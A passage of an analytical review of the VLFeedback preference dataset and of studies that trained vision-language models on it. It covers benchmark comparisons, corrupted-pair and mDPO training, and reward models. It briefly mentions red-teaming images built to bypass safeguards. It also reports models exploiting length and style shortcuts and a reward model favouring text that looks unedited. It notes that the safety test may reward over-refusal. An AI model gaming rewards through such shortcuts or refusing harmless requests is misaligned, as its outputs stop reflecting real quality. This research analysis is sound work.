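Li and colleagues trained more models on different fractions of VLFeedback and tested them on MME and MM-Vet. Scores barely changed until the fraction exceeded a fifth. The MM-Vet score then rose from 45.1 to 49.9 at the full dataset, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers conclude that preference training needs a minimum amount of data and that collecting more labels would improve scores further.

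The number of training steps could also explain part of this curve. If every run made three passes through its data, as the main run did, a model trained on a fifth of the pairs received a fifth of the updates. Training longer on the smaller sets would have shown whether the amount of data or the number of updates mattered.

The same issue affects the rule-based controls. Li and colleagues don't say how many pairs these controls used, but their description suggests the "longest answer wins" rule produced one pair per instruction, which would be about 80,000 pairs, or a fifth of the full set. The other rule works only for instructions that GPT-4V answered, about a third of the total. Too little data could explain why these models failed to improve, but not why they got worse.

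### AI labels compared with human labels

Li and colleagues claim that AI-annotated preferences bring more comprehensive improvements than human-annotated ones. They tested this by training one model on RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues' set of 1,400 human corrections, and another on 1,400 pairs from VLFeedback. For the VLFeedback pairs, they chose prompts at random and took the highest- and lowest-scored answers to each.

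The VLFeedback pairs improved MME perception and MM-Vet and left MME cognition and MMHal-Bench about the same. RLHF-V improved MMHal-Bench but lowered MME cognition and MM-Vet. Each dataset thus helped most with what it covers, since RLHF-V is entirely about hallucination and VLFeedback ranges from documents to medical images.

This doesn't show whether GPT-4V or people make better annotators, because the prompts and answers differed as well as the labels. The two answers in an RLHF-V pair differ in a few corrected segments, whereas a VLFeedback pair contains a good answer and a bad one, usually from different models. Yu and colleagues designed RLHF-V for a variant of DPO that gives the corrected segments extra weight, but Li and colleagues used the same training protocol as in their main experiments. In a fair test, people and GPT-4V would label the same pairs, and one model would be trained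 on each set of labels.

Results from other teams' models also suggest that the narrow subject matter, not the human labelling, causes the losses on other benchmarks. In Li and colleagues' tests, training on Sun and colleagues' human hallucination labels raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.76 to 2.05 but lowered MME perception from 1315.7 to 1203.3. POVID, which uses no human labels and creates rejected answers automatically by inserting hallucinations, had a similar effect on LLaVA-1.5, raising MMHal-Bench from 2.42 to 2.69 and lowering MME perception from 1510.7 to 1423.9.

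The small VLFeedback run is also hard to reconcile with the scaling test. Its 1,400 prompts are less than 2% of the dataset, yet scores in the scaling test hardly changed with less than 20% of the data. Choosing the best and worst answers may have made the pairs more informative, and the length of training may matter too. According to the preprint, the small runs lasted 1,000 steps, which at 256 pairs per step would mean about 180 passes through the data. With so many passes and each model trained only once, the differences between the two models may be partly due to overfitting or chance.

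### Safety training

Training on all of VLFeedback made no clear difference to safety, which Li and colleagues attribute to the small share of red-teaming data. They therefore trained a separate model on only the red-teaming data. On RTVLM, a test of how models handle harmful or sensitive requests, this model averaged 7.19 out of 10, compared with 5.71 for Qwen-VL-Chat. More than half of the gain came from better resistance to images designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The training did not harm basic perception, as the MME perception score rose slightly from 1439.1 to 1450.9.

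Silkie has the broad benchmark gains and the red-teaming model has the better safety score, so no single model in the paper shows both sets of improvements.

The safety test was also close to the training data. Both came from RTVLM and covered the same four kinds of request, although the researchers kept their items separate. The version of GPT-4V that scored the training answers also graded the test, this time with criteria written by people. The result shows that the model learned to give answers that GPT-4V rates as safe in these four areas, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. The test also rewards refusing many requests, and Li and colleagues don't report whether the model started to refuse harmless ones.

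## What happened when others trained on the data

Li and colleagues made both VLFeedback and Silkie, so results from other models and teams are a better test of the data. Li's team repeated the training on two versions of LLaVA-Next, a successor to LLaVA. One was LLaVA-Next-Vicuna-7B, also known as LLaVA 1.6-7B. In the Apple study *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), which uses the second name, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues trained the same model on the same data and got different results.

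### One model, two results

TextVQA tests whether a model can read text in pictures, and GQA has questions about objects and how they relate. Both expect short answers. LLaVA-Bench has open-ended questions, and a GPT-4 model grades the answers. Li and colleagues did not report results for LLaVA-Next on these three benchmarks or on POPE.

| Benchmark | Li and colleagues: before | After | Amirloo and colleagues: before | After |
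|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 38.2 | 44.1 | 43.94 | 43.85 |
| MMHal-Bench | 2.67 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| POPE | – | – | 86.40 | 81.84 |
| TextVQA | – | – | 64.85 | 62.93 |
| GQA | – | – | 64.23 | 62.54 |
| LLaVA-Bench | – | – | 80.85 | 90.55 |

The trained models score almost the same on the two benchmarks that both teams used. But the untrained model's MM-Vet score was 5.7 points lower in Li and colleagues' test than in the other team's, which accounts for nearly all of the gain they report. Differences in the evaluation code, the prompt format or the version of GPT-4 that graded the answers could have caused this gap, but neither paper discusses it. Li and colleagues' other LLaVA-Next model, built on Mistral-7B, started at 43.8 on MM-Vet and gained only 0.4 points. The large MM-Vet gain on the Vicuna version is therefore weak evidence that VLFeedback improves general visual skill.

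The evidence on hallucination is a little better. The Mistral version's score on MMHal-Bench rose from 2.98 to 3.31, and Amirloo and colleagues found a gain from 2.75 to 2.99 when they let the judge see the images. A 0.3-point difference is equivalent to about five of the 96 answers going from the lowest grade to the highest.

The training settings differed too. Li and colleagues made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Amirloo and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and values of β, with three, five or seven passes, and reported the best result. Longer training may have moved their model further from its starting point, in which case a single pass might have lowered its POPE score less.

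### Better chat, worse object recognition

A model can gain ten points on LLaVA-Bench and lose 4.6 on POPE because the two benchmarks measure different things. GPT-4V's scoring guide favoured answers that add insight and context, and a model that has learned to write such answers can do so on LLaVA-Bench's open questions, which GPT-4 grades. POPE accepts only a yes or no about whether an object is present. Few of VLFeedback's pairs test this, and some of those that do have the wrong label, like the one about the wall clock.

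Much of the LLaVA-Bench gain probably comes from the style of the answers. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untrained 34-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.6, which got 88.35. But the larger model was ahead on every other benchmark in the study, by ten points on MM-Vet. The trained model's descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects known to be in the pictures (66.7%, down from 68.1% before training), so its answers had not become more complete in that sense.

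Amirloo and colleagues also doubt some of the benchmarks. They checked 100 POPE answers marked as wrong and found that the official answer was itself wrong or debatable in about 20. Some of these depend on whether a truck counts as a car. Such faults limit how high a good model can score, but they were the same before and after training, so they are unlikely to explain a fall of 4.6 points.

When the researchers compared two models on MMHal-Bench, they disagreed with GPT-4's grading of 21 of the 96 questions. In one case, the reference answer was that the picture showed four people. A model answered that there were four, "a man, a woman, and two children", and GPT-4 marked this as a hallucination because it was not given the picture and the reference didn't mention the children. In another, GPT-4 failed to flag a side view of a backpack that a model had invented. The researchers' version,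 MMHalBench-V, keeps the questions and grading instructions but gives the image to GPT-4o, which they found matched human judgment better.

### A rival's test on LLaVA-1.5

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained the older LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLFeedback in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They were promoting their own dataset, POVID, and compared it with VLFeedback and other alternatives.

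The share of image descriptions with an invented object, measured by CHAIR, fell from 66.8% to 56.3%, and the MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.42 to 2.62. The POPE score fell from 85.90 to 83.72. Silkie's POPE score had also fallen slightly, so all three base models scored lower on this test after training.

The LLaVA-Bench score also fell, from 63.4 to 62.1, unlike in the Apple study. Most of the loss was in detailed descriptions, where the score dropped from 53.4 to 49.3. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many real objects the descriptions covered, so some of the improvement on CHAIR may come from mentioning fewer objects.

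In the POVID paper's own comparison, POVID did better than VLFeedback on all eight measures, with invented objects in 31.8% of descriptions. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so the size of this lead needs independent confirmation.

### Datasets of equal size

Amirloo and colleagues drew 5,000 random examples from each of VLFeedback, POVID and the human-corrected RLHF-V, and trained LLaVA 1.6-7B on each sample with DPO. They then used VLFeedback to build the new kinds of pairs in the last four rows of the table, where GPT-4 created the rejected answer by inserting errors into the chosen one.

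| Training data | POPE | MMHalBench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| VLFeedback, full set | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 43.9 | 66.7 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 | 68.0 |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 71.8 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| Corrupted, all instructions | 85.6 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 68.7 |
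| Corrupted, LLaVA instructions | 87.6 | 2.96 | 86.6 | 41.5 | 70.4 |
| Corrupted, GPT-4V's answers chosen | 86.8 | 3.02 | 86.8 | 40.1 | 69.1 |
| Corrupted, LLaVA's answers chosen | 87.5 | 3.01 | 88.6 | 42.2 | 70.1 |

Training on RLHF-V reduced hallucination the most, but it lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by almost nine points and the MM-Vet score by four. The resulting model also mentioned fewer real objects, so it may have hallucinated less partly because it described less. Li and colleagues had found a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen-VL-Chat on RLHF-V. When the datasets were the same size, POVID no longer beat VLFeedback on hallucination in open answers, but it still did on POPE.

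Increasing the VLFeedback training data from 5,000 examples to the full set raised the model's LLaVA-Bench score by 7.5 points and lowered its POPE score by 4.5, while its hallucination score stayed the same. For this model, training on more of GPT-4V's rankings strengthened the chat style but did not further improve faithfulness.

### Corrupted answers instead of ranked ones

For the corrupted pairs, Amirloo and colleagues kept an answer that GPT-4V had ranked best and asked GPT-4 to change details such as objects, colours, counts or positions. The altered answer had to be plausible enough that a reader without the picture could not spot the error. When they tried cruder corruptions, the trained models got worse.

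With 5,000 examples each, corruption scored higher than ranking on MMHalBench-V (3.33 against 3.00) and LLaVA-Bench, but its MM-Vet score fell by five points. The researchers then varied one factor at a time.

First, they used only instructions from LLaVA, which the model had already seen during SFT. They conclude that new instructions offer no substantial benefit. POPE and MM-Vet scores improved with the familiar instructions, but the hallucination score fell from 3.33 to 2.96, a larger change than most of the differences in the table. They suggest that longer answers may have caused the drop.

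Next, they compared chosen answers from GPT-4V with chosen answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one being trained. Training on GPT-4V's answers worked no better, and the LLaVA version scored higher on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet. This is probably because the two answers in a corrupted pair share most of their wording and style, so the model gains little from imitating the style of the chosen answer. The LLaVA version still relied on GPT-4V's rankings to select its answers.

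Training on the version with LLaVA's answers worked about as well as training on the full ranked dataset, with about a sixteenth as many examples. The resulting model scored two points lower on LLaVA-Bench and slightly lower on MM-Vet, did equally well on hallucination, and scored almost six points higher on POPE.

Amirloo and colleagues also generated errors with their own method instead of GPT-4. They hid about 99% of the image features from LLaVA 1.6-7B and had it complete sentences from the chosen answer, so it had to fill in details with little information from the image. With 5,000 of VLFeedback's best answers as the chosen ones, the trained model reached 88.1 on POPE and 86.7 on LLaVA-Bench. Its MMHalBench-V score of 2.87 was lower than with GPT-4's corruptions but higher than the model's score before this training.

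### Training that ignores the image

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why ranked pairs do so little to improve faithfulness. They used ordinary DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 of VLFeedback's preference pairs, all with instructions from LLaVA. Then they removed every image from the training data and trained the same base model again. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

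The DPO loss allows this because it falls whenever the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer widens, whatever the reason. If chosen answers tend to be longer or more detailed, the model can lower the loss by favouring length and detail without using the picture. No term in the loss depends on whether the same answer would be less suitable for a different picture.

Wang and colleagues added such a term. Their method, mDPO, pairs the original image m with a damaged version m′, a random crop of less than 20% of the picture, and keeps the question q and the chosen answer y₊ the same:

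−log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|m, q) / π₀(y₊|m, q) ) − log( π(y₊|m′, q) / π₀(y₊|m′, q) ) ] ).

The text is identical on both sides, so a general preference for certain wording cancels out. The model can lower this loss only by making the answer more likely with the full image than with the crop. A third term,

−log σ( β log( π(y₊|m, q) / π₀(y₊|m, q) ) ),

penalises the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training, which ordinary DPO permits. The full loss is the sum of the three.

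Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28, and mDPO raised it to 2.96. Removing mDPO's image comparison lowered the score to 2.36, and removing its third term lowered it to 2.50, so the image comparison contributed more. Half of mDPO's lead over DPO comes from the 12 questions that assume something false about the picture, where the average grade rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On Object HalBench, 44.3% of descriptions contained invented objects after DPO, and 27.0% did after mDPO. The mDPO model also described less, and its coverage of real objects on AMBER fell from 74.1% to 67.4%. The gain was smaller on the larger LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 2.14 on MMHal-Bench with DPO and 2.39 with mDPO.

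The test without images provides limited evidence because it used one small model and a 96-question benchmark. DPO with images had gained only 0.17 points, so little improvement could have come from the images. The success of the added image term is stronger evidence that ordinary DPO had left visual information unused.

Wang and colleagues also found that more data did not help ordinary DPO, whereas Li and colleagues' scores kept rising up to the full dataset. Both findings can be right, because ten thousand pairs are well under a fifth of VLFeedback, and Li and colleagues saw almost no gain in that range either.

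### Reward models trained on VLFeedback

Amirloo and colleagues also trained reward models on the dataset, which shows more directly what a model can learn from its labels. A reward model based on LLaVA 1.6-7B predicted 82% of GPT-4V's preferences on VLFeedback pairs it had not seen. It picked the better answer in 76% of POVID's pairs. On RLHF-V's pairs, where the better answer is a human correction, it was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

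The base model, LLaVA 1.6-7B, did better when the researchers simply showed it an image and two answers and asked which had fewer hallucinations. It chose the human-corrected answer in 82% of the RLHF-V pairs. That prompt named hallucination as the main criterion, whereas VLFeedback's labels mix faithfulness with helpfulness and ethics, so the comparison doesn't measure label quality alone. Still, it suggests that training on the combined score can leave a model's existing ability to detect errors unused.

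VLFeedback was still the best of the three datasets for training a reward model. One trained on POVID picked the better answer in 99% of POVID pairs but only 34% of RLHF-V pairs, far worse than guessing. The researchers suspect it had learned to score text higher if it looked unedited. The unedited answer is the better one in POVID but the worse one in RLHF-V. Reinforcement learning collapsed with the POVID reward model, while it stayed stable with the VLFeedback one. The resulting models did not reliably beat plain DPO.

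### Length, style and the choice of pairs

The POVID result suggests that edited pairs can contain their own shortcuts. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these shortcuts in *VAPR* by making the edits as small as possible. They had GPT-4o edit 30,000 reference answers from LLaVA's SFT data, changing only the words that mattered for the task, such as "four planes" to "six planes".

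They measured how different the two answers in a pair were by counting the word changes needed to turn one into the other. The average was 6 in VaPR, 30 in POVID and 62 in RLAIF-V, a dataset in which a model ranks sampled answers. The average length difference was 3 tokens (words or parts of words) in VaPR, and 15 to 27 in the four other AI-labelled datasets they measured. VLFeedback wasn't one of them, but the two answers in its pairs usually come from different models, so they probably differ a great deal.

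The model trained on POVID soon ranked every pair correctly, which Wadhawan and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on length and style. With VaPR, it improved more slowly and did not reach a perfect score. VaPR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's LLaVA-Bench score from 64.8 to 76.2 and left its POPE score almost unchanged, at 85.4 compared with 85.9. SFT on the same chosen answers lowered most scores, so the gain came from the contrast between good and bad answers. Scores over ten benchmarks improved by an average of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5 models but only 1.5% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL, which had less room to improve.

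The editing may not require a strong proprietary model. When the open model Qwen3-32B made the edits, the trained models reached 99% of the performance they achieved with GPT-4o's edits.

Another option is to keep ranked answers but select among them. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues did this for UltraFeedback, the text-only dataset on which Li and colleagues modelled VLFeedback. For each instruction, they calculated the average and the variance of the answers' scores. They set aside the third of the instructions with the highest variance and split the rest by average score. In the higher-scoring half, a third of all the instructions, the answers were all good and similar in quality.

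Llama 3 8B trained on that third with SimPO, a relative of DPO, had a win rate of 25.2% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, compared with 17.5% when trained on the full dataset. With DPO, the selected third came close to the full dataset (17.7% against 18.2%), while the high-variance third reached only 8.6%. But for Mistral-7B with DPO, the selected third did no better on AlpacaEval than a random third.

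These results come from text-only data, and selecting image data this way would depend on scores from an annotator that sometimes misreads the picture. The results still cast doubt on Li and colleagues' pairing of the best and worst answers in their small comparison with RLHF-V, because those pairs have the widest gap in quality and probably differ most in style.
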